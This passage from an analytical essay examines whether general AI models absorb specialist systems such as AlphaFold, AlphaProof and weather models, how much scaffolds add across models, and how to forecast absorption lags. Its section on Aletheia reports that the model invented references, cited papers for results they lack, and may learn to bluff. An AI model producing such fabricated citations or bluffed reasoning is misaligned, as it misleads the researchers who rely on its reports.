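Kohli presented the change as part of the company's move from single grand challenges to Gemini-powered systems that help scientists and may eventually automate parts of their work. There may also have been commercial reasons. Scientific American cited reports of tension at Google over Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away, because it earned the company prestige but hardly any direct revenue. On August 5, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026).

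Outside scientists were not alarmed, mainly because they thought the team had finished its job. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear measure of success, and then "they did it". Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group developed some of the methods AlphaFold built on, said she would have done the same. The database and the prediction server are still running. DeepMind had also released the code for running AlphaFold 3 and made its weights available to academics, and independent groups have built their own versions.

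Google absorbed part of the AlphaFold team, but there is no sign that Gemini absorbed the ability to predict protein structures. If it had, Google would have had a reason to retire AlphaFold, but it kept the system. The team's break-up is good evidence of where Google expects future discoveries to come from, but we can infer little from it about what a general model can do, especially since several of the researchers went to other specialist projects.

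### Weather

AI weather models such as Google's WeatherNext take the current state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predict its state a few hours later. They then use each prediction as the starting point for the next. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast takes 40 predictions. Developers train these models on decades of past weather, reconstructed from observations.

No general model appears to make competitive global weather forecasts without a specialized forecasting system. A chatbot that tells someone to take an umbrella tomorrow is normally passing on a forecast it looked up. Writing a global forecast as text would be far too slow. A system that tracks six quantities at 37 heights above each of the million or so points on a quarter-degree grid would produce about 230 million numbers for each six-hour step. A language model that wrote 100 numbers a second would need almost four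 weeks to write out one step.

A general model could avoid writing out the numbers if developers gave it a separate input and output for grids. It would then contain something very like a weather model, and it is unclear what its language component would add to the forecast. General models can also help by writing forecasting programs, but these programs are new specialists, as with the chess engines. Quartz lists solar forecasting among the uses of Google's tool for generating and scoring thousands of programs.

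### Calling the specialist

Science Skills, Google's bundle of biological databases and tools, is an example of tool use in practice. Agents can use it through Antigravity, Google's agent platform. It includes the AlphaFold database, AlphaGenome and UniProt, a catalogue of proteins. In Google's internal test, researchers analysed a rare disease caused by mutations in a gene called AK2.

To study a mutation that changes a protein, an agent could look up the protein's sequence in UniProt, fetch AlphaFold's predicted structure, and check whether the altered amino acid is in an important position. It could also use AlphaGenome to predict how the DNA change is likely to affect the gene's activity. The general model selects what to look up and interprets the combined results, while AlphaFold and AlphaGenome supply the predictions.

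The agent may not need to run AlphaFold, because it can look up finished predictions in the database. For a newly designed protein, which the database wouldn't include, the agent would need access to AlphaFold itself or a similar tool.

### Does the tool count?

People disagree about whether a general model with such a tool has the specialist's ability, and tests differ on this too. Game Arena bans tools because its organisers want to know how well the model itself plays. Google's test of Science Skills measured how quickly researchers got a result, so it did not matter which part of the system had predicted the structure.

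One argument for counting the tool is that we already judge people this way. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet can do the accounts, and a biologist who uses AlphaFold can find out a protein's likely shape. Hassabis's remark that a digital system has no clear boundary between itself and its tools also supports counting the tool. The boundary is even less clear in Queen, because its developers could describe Leela's network as a tool that the language model consults or as part of one model, and Queen's moves would be the same.

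The difference between calling a specialist system and having its ability in the model's own weights matters for two practical reasons. First, an agent that depends on AlphaGenome's online service loses the ability if Google withdraws the service, while an ability in the weights lasts as long as the model does. Second, a model that only passes on a specialist's answers may fail to detect errors in them. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict these shapes. An agent that treats one predicted shape as the protein's only shape could confidently draw a false conclusion about what a mutation does.

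Researchers could test for this second problem by giving agents cases where the specialist is known to fail. Whether an agent spots the failures or repeats them would show whether it has some understanding of its own or only access to the specialist's predictions. An agent could pass this test even if it could never have made the predictions itself.

Someone who wants to know what AI can do for a hospital next year is right to count the combined system. The stepping-stone argument is only about whether the specialist's ability passes into the general model, so even an agent that used AlphaFold perfectly would not be a case of absorption.

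### What sets these domains apart

Four differences might explain why general models passed the specialists in some domains and not in others:

| Domain | Form of the data | How to check an answer | Value to a company that sells general models | Cost of using the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Text | Run tests | Very high | High: up to a million programs per problem for AlphaCode |
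| Mathematics | Text | Lean or a trained judge | Fairly high, partly as practice in reasoning | High: up to three days per problem for AlphaProof |
| Chess and Go | Short lists of moves | Rules of the game, or an engine | Low | Very low: a good engine runs on a laptop |
| Protein structure | Positions of atoms | Laboratory experiment | High in drug discovery, but little direct revenue so far | Low: a free database and server |
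| Weather | Grids of measurements | Wait for the weather, or use past records | High for some customers | Low once someone has trained the system |

A lack of ways to check answers explains only part of the specialists' lead. Chess and Go have exact rules and engines that can grade any move, which is a better check than mathematicians have for most proofs, yet general models still play both games badly. Weather forecasters can score a new model against decades of records. Among these domains, only protein structure prediction is short of checks, because a laboratory can take months to test a new prediction. Companies can use reinforcement learning where answers can be checked, but they still need a reason to do so.

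The form of the data matters for proteins and weather, but it can't be the main obstacle for general models in chess, because people have written chess games down as text for centuries.

The specialist systems for chess, proteins and weather all need little computation to run, so under the break-even condition, companies have little reason to replace them. AlphaProof could take days on one problem, so replacing it could save a lot of computation.

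Companies expect training in programming and mathematics to improve a model's reasoning in other areas, and they use coding models to speed up their own research. They have much less reason to expect either benefit from training on atomic coordinates.

The specialists' lead in these domains is therefore evidence mainly against step 3 of the stepping-stone argument, that companies have good reason to absorb specialists. It is weaker evidence about step 2, whether they could. In chess, experiments with small models suggest that a company could close much of the gap if it wanted to. For proteins and weather, nobody seems to have seriously tried with a general model, so we don't know how difficult it would be.

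The problems that AlphaFold left open may be a better test of why general models lag on protein structure. Moult lists predicting how proteins change shape and how molecules bind to them among those that "certainly aren't fully solved yet". Good predictions would be valuable for designing drugs, and no cheap specialized system makes them reliably yet. If general models solve these problems first, the availability of cheap specialized tools was probably the main reason they lagged on protein structure. If another specialized system solves them first despite serious attempts with general models, the form of the data is probably a bigger obstacle than the economic explanation implies.

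## Whether better models need less scaffolding

If training absorbs what a scaffold does, the same scaffold should help each new model less. Noam Brown expects that models will eventually need no scaffolds. On the moving-scaffold view, engineers will keep building new ones that are worth using. Measurements could help decide between these views, but people use "the gain from scaffolding" to mean three different quantities.

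### Three kinds of gain

The *old-scaffold gain* is what a scaffold built for an earlier model adds to a new one. The *current-scaffold gain* is what the best scaffold available today adds to the same model. The *cost saving* is how much cheaper a scaffold makes it to reach a score that the model could also reach without it. In these invented figures, engineers build a new scaffold for each of three successive models:

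| Model | Alone | With the 2025 scaffold | With the best current scaffold | Old-scaffold gain | Current-scaffold gain | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points | 2-fold |
| 2026 | 50% | 58% | 70% | 8 points | 20 points | 5-fold |
| 2027 | 70% | 71% | 90% | 1 point | 20 points | 5-fold |

By 2027 the 2025 scaffold is almost useless, as Brown would predict, but developers still gain 20 points from scaffolding. The money scaffolding saves can change independently of both the old scaffold's usefulness and the 20-point gain. For example, a scaffold that stops a model from repeating failed attempts may make it much cheaper to run without raising its best score.

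Even a model described as working "alone" usually relies on some code. If it uses tools, it needs at least a loop that runs each command and returns the result, so most studies compare an elaborate scaffold with a simple one.

### Scaffolds compared across 18 models

Gundlach and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. Most models ran both in a scaffold designed for the test and in a general one, where the model takes every action by writing Python code.

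The researchers tested whether the model or the scaffold explained more of the differences in accuracy at a given price. They converted each accuracy a into log-odds, log(a/(1 − a)), which gives more weight to gains near 100%, so going from 94% to 95% counts about five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. In a regression, price and benchmark explained 52% of the variation in these scores. Adding the scaffold's identity explained more of the remaining variation than adding the model's.

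This result depends on which models and scaffolds were on the leaderboard. All the models came from leading companies, and including much weaker ones would have made the choice of model look more important. Gundlach and colleagues pointed out that the baseline matters too, since many scaffolds would have looked far better compared with a baseline that had no tools.

Some scaffolds helped every model. One that had models debug their own scientific programs consistently made them cheaper to run and more accurate. But on GAIA, a test of general assistants, switching to a specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. The ranking changed so much that any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order.

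The researchers found that switching scaffolds cut costs 100-fold in extreme cases. They compared this saving with the fall in the price of a given level of performance, which is about tenfold a year, so the best switch was worth roughly two years of progress in models. But a saving measured at one time doesn't show whether the next model will benefit as much.

### Stronger and weaker models in the same scaffolds

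Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested more directly whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. Starace registered predictions before collecting the data, including one that the gap between the best and worst scaffold would be smaller for stronger models. The experiment ran five models in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct** is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.
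- **Planner-actor-rater** has one copy of the model divide up the task, another carry out the parts and a third review the work.
- **Planner-then-executor** has the model write a plan without using tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

The design called for three attempts at each of 53 easier and 86 harder GAIA questions. A software fault caused many of the Claude models' runs to fail, so the gaps below leave out the affected runs:

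| Model | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Among the three Claude models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on easier questions shrank steadily from the weakest model, Haiku, to the strongest, Opus. On harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of all, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater. GPT-5.5 did about equally well in every scaffold. Its small gaps may be mostly noise, because random error alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of three scores.

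Starace rejected the prediction. The results for Opus resemble what we would expect under the moving-scaffold view, since the choice of scaffold hardly mattered on questions the model could already answer but mattered a great deal on harder ones. But GPT-5.5, also a leading model, didn't follow this pattern.

The experiment may also have overstated how much scaffolds help. Starace turned off the models' reasoning modes to control costs, so the planning scaffolds may have restored an ability the models already had from training. The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools and gave Opus similar gains over ReAct, as we would expect if the tools caused much of the difference. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are model sizes that Anthropic sells side by side, so comparing them is only a rough substitute for comparing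 successive generations.

The planning scaffolds often used fewer steps. On the harder questions, models made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt in ReAct and about 6 in planner-then-executor. Gemini in planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination on these questions, at 86%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet in planner-actor-rater.

### When a simple loop is enough

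METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, found much smaller differences in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR usually measures this with ReAct or with Triframe, a scaffold in which several copies of a model propose each action and others rate the proposals. The study tested whether the AI companies' own programming scaffolds, on which engineers had spent far more work, would give longer horizons.

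Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not clearly outperform ReAct and Triframe. The researcher repeated the comparison on many random resamplings of the results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the model's horizon.

METR had earlier put considerable effort into tuning scaffolds on its own tasks, including two to three engineer-weeks for two of the models in its original study of time horizons. The gains were apparently small compared with those from waiting six months for companies to improve their models' post-training, the stage that includes RL. This suggests that current scaffolds do only modestly better than a decent simple loop on well-defined programming tasks.

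Scaffolds may matter more in ordinary use than in METR's tests. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in what people could do with AI came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. METR's result doesn't rule this out, because these scaffolds are designed for a user who checks in from time to time, and METR's tests have no user. In those tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, as if a user could reply.

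Formal mathematics allows a cleaner comparison, because Lean can check every answer. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a simple loop could match scaffolds that tell a model how to search for a proof. Their scaffold, also called h1, lets a model edit a Lean file, see the errors after each edit and look up known theorems. When a checker rejects its proof, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. The scaffold does not tell it to plan or to break the problem into parts.

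With the same language model, h1 usually matched or beat the more elaborate scaffolds. One of these was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*), which develops a population of unfinished proofs and can call AlphaProof, the 2024 specialist, to fill gaps. On five open Erdős problems, h1 succeeded in 82.5% of attempts at an average of $121 per success, and Nexus in 76% at $317. On a sixth problem, all 16 of h1's attempts failed and Nexus succeeded. *Eureka* (2026) notes a similar pattern in Google's own tests, where a basic loop solved the same nine Erdős problems as Nexus but cost more on the hardest.

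In another comparison, Moalla and colleagues found that the MerLean scaffold solved 10 of 23 theorems with Claude Opus 4.7, one more than h1. When they moved h1 to Opus 4.8, it solved 13, which they described as the newer model closing the gap. This is good evidence that a better model can replace an old scaffold. But they did not run MerLean with Opus 4.8, and they acknowledged that it would probably have improved too, so we don't know whether MerLean would still have helped with the newer model.

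The details of a simple loop still made a large difference. With Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 69 of 100 university contest problems, while another simple loop, AxProverBase, solved 18. AxProverBase makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of errors. h1 solved 49 without its tools for looking up theorems and testing fragments of proofs. Moalla and colleagues concluded that engineers should focus on giving models good access to tools and feedback, and let the model choose how to write the proof. This may reconcile METR's results with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Badly designed scaffolds can waste much of a model's ability, but once a model has convenient tools, telling it how to work adds little on most tasks.

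*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 in a simple loop resolved 147, at a similar cost of about $10 each. Opus 4.8 came out three months after the model inside Nexus, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the simpler scaffold from that of the newer model. In a separate test with the models held fixed, a more elaborate scaffold with sub-agents and a permanent memory didn't change the number of conjectures resolved.

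The apparently large cost savings in this field also combine the effects of scaffolds and models. The *Eureka* service proved 670 of 672 university contest problems with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap general model, at 1/21 to 1/440 of the cost of most other systems that did about as well. Much of that saving must come from the model's low price. One simple feature of the service, restarting from saved work, raised the number of olympiad problems it proved from 5 to 22 out of 24.

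### Aletheia

The strongest systems for research mathematics are typically scaffolds built around leading general models, according to Aarhus University, where one of the mathematicians behind AlphaProof Nexus works. Google's Aletheia is an early example that works in ordinary language. It runs three agents on Gemini Deep Think:

1. A generator writes a solution to the problem.
2. A verifier reads the solution and marks it as complete, fixable or critically flawed.
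3. A reviser corrects a fixable solution and returns it to the verifier. If the flaw is critical, the generator starts again.

The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or the agents reach the attempt limit. A model could check its work within one chain of thought, but *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini found more of its mistakes when it read only the finished solution. The paper suggests that training may encourage a model to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning can make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

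Olympiad mathematics shows how the benefit of this kind of loop has changed. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2025, a hand-built scaffold in which models checked and refined their proofs helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 solve five of the six olympiad problems, far more than they solved without it. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved all six new problems in Anthropic's standard coding agent, so a special olympiad scaffold could not have raised its score.

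In Google's tests, a scaffold still improved results after the model itself had improved greatly. By January 2026, Feng and colleagues had trained a version of Deep Think that needed about a hundredth of the computation to match the July 2025 version on 30 olympiad-style problems. Aletheia, which used the same base model as the new version, still beat it at every level of computation they tested, with a score of 93%. This comparison comes close to measuring the current-scaffold gain, but it covers only one generation of model, and Deep Think itself already explores several solutions in parallel.

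Python reduced Aletheia's calculation errors only slightly, which Feng and colleagues took as a sign that Gemini already calculated well. Web search was still needed because the model invented references without it. Even with search, it sometimes cited a real paper for a result the paper did not contain.

Aletheia's verifier is much less reliable on research problems than Lean. Google ran Aletheia on 700 open Erdős problems, and it returned solutions to 212. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of these and found 137 wrong. Only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and four of those were new. A verifier that uses ordinary language can check solutions to almost any problem, but here people still had to find the few good answers.

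### Co-Scientist's tournament

Co-Scientist is a scaffold for proposing scientific hypotheses. Usually neither a proof checker nor a quick experiment can settle which hypothesis is best, so copies of Gemini judge them instead. As Google DeepMind describes it, one agent proposes hypotheses, another groups similar ones to keep the search varied, and a third reviews them for errors and novelty. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, often by staging a debate about them, and gives each an Elo rating. Other agents combine and refine the top-rated hypotheses and send the results back to be ranked again, while a supervisor decides which agents to run next.

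Elo ratings let the system rank thousands of ideas without comparing every pair. Under the usual rule, the winner of a comparison gains K(1 − E) points, where K is a constant and E is its chance of winning as predicted from the two ratings. With K = 32, an idea gains 16 points for beating an equally rated one and about 24 for beating one rated 200 points higher.

AlphaGo helped to inspire Co-Scientist's tournament of ideas. Gemini picks the winners, whereas the rules of Go determine who wins a game, so a high rating could reflect a persuasive argument for a false hypothesis. This is one reason the system also checks claims against papers and databases, and why Google worked with laboratories to test some of the system's ideas.

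### AlphaEvolve's population of programs

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model proposes a change to a promising one, and an evaluator scores the new program. The best of the thousands of candidates become starting points for further changes, and the evaluator automatically discards the bad ones. This loop found a better way to multiply matrices and also improved the scheduling of work in a data centre.

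AlphaProof Nexus applies this idea to proofs, where no exact score is available. Its programs are Lean proofs with gaps. Lean can confirm that a proof is finished but can't determine which of two unfinished proofs is closer. Nexus therefore uses a cheaper Gemini model to rank them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and turns the rankings into Elo ratings. These ratings then influence which proof the system works on next, as Adamczewski describes. Much of the system's machinery makes up for the missing score, and a simple loop with a good model could often do without that part.

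### Teams of agents

In December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which dates from the 1980s. The conjecture concerns *class groups*, finite groups that measure how far a number system is from having unique factorisation into primes. Each class group has 1, 5, 25 or more elements that give the identity when five copies of the element are combined. The conjecture predicts that the average number of these elements is 2 for number systems built on the square root of a negative number.

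Cogentic, a scaffold that coordinates many agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents and also used Aletheia 2. A second paper from the same work shows that a positive proportion of such number systems have a class group whose size is divisible by three.

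Cogentic also works outside number theory. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in November Cogentic had produced six papers in one day, on subjects including cryptography, game theory and computational complexity. Google appears not to have published a comparison with Gemini 4 working alone, so we don't know how much the team of agents contributed.

Another Google scaffold, Teamwork, is more general still. Google (2026) used it with Gemini 3.7 Flash to solve seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and to build a simulated processor that could start an operating system. OpenAI has worked on a larger scale. Moalla and colleagues note that when it resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. Their simple loop works on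 a single file, and they left open what an equally simple design would look like for so many agents.

Most of these scaffolds have a general search procedure, and depend on their domain mainly through the way they judge candidates:

| Scaffold | What it searches over | What judges the candidates | What ties it to a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | Written solutions | A Gemini verifier | Instructions and training for mathematics |
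| Co-Scientist | Hypotheses | Gemini debates, checked against papers | Biological databases and AlphaFold |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | An automatic evaluator | The evaluator, which differs for each problem |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Unfinished Lean proofs | Lean and a Gemini rater | Lean and AlphaProof |
| Cogentic | Mathematical arguments | Lean for the final Cohen–Lenstra theorems | Apparently little beyond mathematics |

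This is a large change from o1-ioi, whose engineers built its strategy around the scoring rules of one contest. It also makes these scaffolds easier to reuse with better models. For example, Google can put a new Gemini into AlphaEvolve without redesigning the search.

### What developers have trained back into models

There is little public evidence that Google has trained Gemini on the outputs of these scaffolds. Feng and colleagues do not mention training a later model on Aletheia's solutions, but they trained the model extensively to use search and browsing because giving it internet access had not been enough. This training moved part of the work of using a tool from the scaffold into the model, while the search engine remained outside the model.

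AlphaEvolve has helped Gemini in a different way, by improving code that Google uses to train it, which cut training time by 1%. This may make the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train, but it is not absorption, because the model learns nothing about mathematics or programming from the change.

NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 mathematical olympiad is the clearest documented case of training a model to do the work of a loop like Aletheia's. NVIDIA used more than half of the examples it made with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to train a copy of Nemotron to assess proofs, the verifier's job in Aletheia. It then built a new scaffold around the trained model.

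## What a link between specialists and generalists would mean for forecasts

When a specialist system reaches expert level in some domain, a forecaster may want to predict when a general model will do the same. To do so, the forecaster needs to estimate how long general models take to follow and have some idea of why they follow at all.

### What the old crossing times measured

Most of what forecasters know about how fast specialized systems improve comes from a set of histories by AI Impacts (2020). Each one dates when programs entered the range of human ability in a domain and when they reached the top of it. Chess is the slowest case, covered in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) adds a video game to the board games.

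| Domain | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional level | About 21 |
| ImageNet (sorting pictures) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

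These figures depend on where the researchers put the lower and upper ends of the range. The chess figure starts with a program that an unsourced chart rates at about 800 and ends with Rybka, whose 2006 rating of 2902 exceeded Garry Kasparov's 2851. Ending in 1997, when Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov, would give 40 years, but a player can win a match without being stronger overall. For ImageNet, AI Impacts set the lower end at the median accuracy of five people who tried the task, which was 81%, and the upper end at one trained person's error rate of 5.1%.

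Human brains are very alike, so Yudkowsky expected the range of human ability to be narrow, and long crossings of that range seem odd. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) discusses an explanation by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Harmful mutations keep arising, so people with nearly the same brain design can still differ a lot in ability. AI Impacts pointed out that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that this does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Engineers may therefore need decades to get a program from ordinary to champion play, even though the biological difference between the human players is small.

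In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) treated these systems as informative even though they were all specialists. He counted about two years between the time when no Go program had come close to beating a professional and the time when programs were far better than any human. He thought this bore on his old debate with the economist Robin Hanson. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each domain and on parts built by many specialised companies, which would stop any one system from getting far ahead in many domains at once. AlphaGo Zero had a simple design, ignored centuries of human Go knowledge, and became superhuman after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky accepted that it was not a general AI, but he argued that if general systems were going to improve slowly and one domain at a time, a system without human versatility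 should not have improved this fast.

Hanson argued in a post about AlphaGo on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that most of the value of innovation comes from "many small lumps rather than a few big ones". On that view, the advance in Go was one of the rare big lumps, and a forecast for the whole economy has to average Go with all the domains that had none.

Yudkowsky's estimate of two years and AI Impacts' estimate of thirty are compatible, because most of the thirty years passed before anyone applied deep learning to Go successfully. The ImageNet crossing also began with a deep network, AlexNet, in 2012. In both domains, specialists reached the top within two or three years once a suitable method existed. If a new domain already has a suitable method, two or three years is a better guide than thirty, though that figure comes only from specialists.

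### From a specialist's date to a generalist's

Let T_s(d) be the date when a specialist reaches some level in domain d, and T_g(d) the date when a general model reaches the same level unaided. Then

T_g(d) = T_s(d) + L(d)

where L(d) is the absorption lag. This is true of any two dates, so it predicts nothing until the forecaster knows something about the lag in advance.

A specialist's success can help predict when a general model will follow if the lag is consistent, even if it is long. If general models always followed after 12 years, give or take one, a specialist's success in 2026 would imply a general model's success in 2037–2039. The forecast would be much less precise if lags averaged two years but ranged from a few months to 15 years. Short lags are useful mainly because they leave little room for error, since a lag known to be between zero and one year is known to within a year.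 Where a general model succeeds first, the lag is negative and the specialist gives no warning.

Crossing times carry over to general models only if the lag is the same at both ends of the human range. Subtracting the formula for the bottom of the range from the formula for the top gives

C_g = C_s + L_top − L_bottom

where C_s and C_g are the crossing times of the specialist and the generalist. Chess programs reached beginner level in 1957. Suppose general language models did so in 2023, which makes L_bottom 66 years. If L_top is also 66 years, general models will take 49 years to cross and will pass the best humans in 2072. If they pass the best humans in 2031, L_top is 25 years and they will have crossed in eight. Ratings of leading general models range from novice or casual level on one test to strong amateur level on another, so it is too early to tell which date is closer. But nothing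 guarantees that the two lags are equal, so a forecaster should not apply the 49-year figure to general models directly.

### Counting the cases that have not finished

General models matched specialists after about 1 year in olympiad mathematics and 0.4 years in olympiad programming. No general model is publicly known to have matched AlphaZero at chess after about 9 years, or AlphaFold 2 at protein structure after about 6 years.

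The mean lag for the two successes alone is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 years. This figure is biased low, because a lag enters the average only once it has ended, and short lags end first. AlphaProof reached its olympiad result less than two and a half years ago, so any finished lag that starts from that date must be shorter than two and a half years, however slow general models usually are.

The statistics of waiting times, known as survival analysis, can include the open cases. The simplest model, the exponential, assumes that general models catch up at a constant rate λ, so the chance that a lag lasts longer than t years is e^(−λt). A finished lag of t years contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, the quantity that the best estimate of λ maximises. An open one contributes only e^(−λt), since all we know is that it has lasted at least t years. For the four cases, the product is

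λ² e^(−16.4λ), where 16.4 = 1 + 0.4 + 9 + 6

This is largest when λ = 2/16.4, or about 0.12 per year. The estimated mean lag is therefore 1/λ = 8.2 years, almost 12 times the estimate from the successes alone.

Four cases are too few to trust either number. With only two finished lags, a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 2 years to about 68. Measuring the chess lag from Rybka in 2006 instead of AlphaZero in 2017 also raises the estimate from 8.2 years to 13.7.

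The exponential model also treats all domains as alike, which they probably are not. If the mean lag were 8.2 years everywhere, the chance of two or more out of four lags ending within a year would be only about 7%. Companies wanted their models to be good at mathematics and programming, but had little reason to make them absorb chess or protein structure, where cheap specialists were available. A single average would be wrong for both groups, so it makes more sense to decide which group a new domain resembles before choosing a lag. With a mean lag of 0.7 years, a general model has a 94% chance of catching up within two years, compared with 22% for a mean of 8.2 years.

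The two short lags could also have arisen without any influence from specialists. General models may have become good at hard text problems in 2025 because of RL, regardless of what had been built before. In that case, the lag would be one year for a specialist from 2024 and ten years for one from 2015. Researchers could test this by plotting the general models' dates against the specialists' dates for many domains. The slope would be 1 if the lag were constant and 0 if the specialists' dates were irrelevant. The two finished cases can't distinguish these possibilities because both specialists date from 2024 and both general models from 2025.

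A useful plot would need dates for general models in many more domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers a way to collect comparable measurements without rerunning the experiments. It estimates time horizons from existing benchmark results and corrects for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

### Why ten milestones can count as two

A link between specialists and general models also affects how much we can learn from a series of milestones. Suppose AI passes ten milestones in different domains, on average a year earlier than forecasters expected. These results are good evidence that AI is improving faster than the forecasters thought if they are independent, but weaker evidence if one improvement in RL produced them all, because they are then closer to one surprise than to ten.

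Statisticians express this as an *effective number* of independent observations. Take n measurements, each with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). For independent measurements it would be σ² divided by their number, so the effective number is

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten milestones and r = 0.5, n_eff is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more milestones hardly helps, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

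Suppose that forecasts of a single milestone are typically off by two years (a standard deviation of 2). If the errors on ten milestones are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.63 years, so being a year early on average is 1.6 standard errors from zero. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.5, the standard error is 1.5 years and the same result is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance.

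One guide to a realistic value of r is how closely AI models' rankings on different benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. At r = 0.68, ten milestones would count as 1.4 independent ones.

That is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI warned that newer models trained with more computation do better on almost everything, so benchmark results that span many years tend to correlate. METR's time horizons, for instance, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and forecasters already expect a 2025 model to beat a 2019 one. The formula requires the correlation between surprises, meaning how far each result differs from what forecasters expected, and nobody appears to have published that correlation.

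When surprises in two domains are highly correlated, the first milestone is more useful for forecasting and later ones are less useful. If the surprises have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, a result that comes a year early in one domain should move the forecast for the other about half a year earlier, whereas with no correlation it should not change the forecast.

Whether the correlation extends to a new domain depends on its cause. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because companies pay for work on all of them. A single factor captured about half of the variation in benchmark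 scores, which fits both worlds. A second, much weaker factor separated Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models were good at agentic tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. The post presents this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding.

A similar split was still visible in 2026. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index, 164 to 167. If correlations between abilities depend mostly on what companies choose to fund, a strong correlation between mathematics and programming is little help in forecasting how well general models will predict protein structure, because companies have paid for the first two abilities and not the third.

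### Three kinds of coupling

Specialists and general models can improve together because general models absorb specialists, because a common cause improves both, or because better general models lead to better specialists. These explanations have different implications for how fast general models will improve.

If general models advance by absorbing specialists, they gain abilities one domain at a time, and only as fast as people build specialists worth absorbing. Copying a finished ability can take much less time than developing it, so a general model might pass quickly through the range of human ability in a domain. But it would need another specialist for the next domain. If companies stopped building specialists, general models would improve more slowly, and the end of Google's AlphaFold team would be a reason to expect less from general models in similar fields.

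If specialists and general models improve because of a common cause, ending the specialist projects would have little effect on general models. Specialists succeed earlier because their developers have to get only one domain to work, and their success is an early sign of what the shared methods can do. Forecasters who already track computation and RL closely would learn less from that success, and possibly nothing. General models could improve in many domains at once, faster than the history of specialists suggests, but they could also stall in many at once if computation or suitable data ran short.

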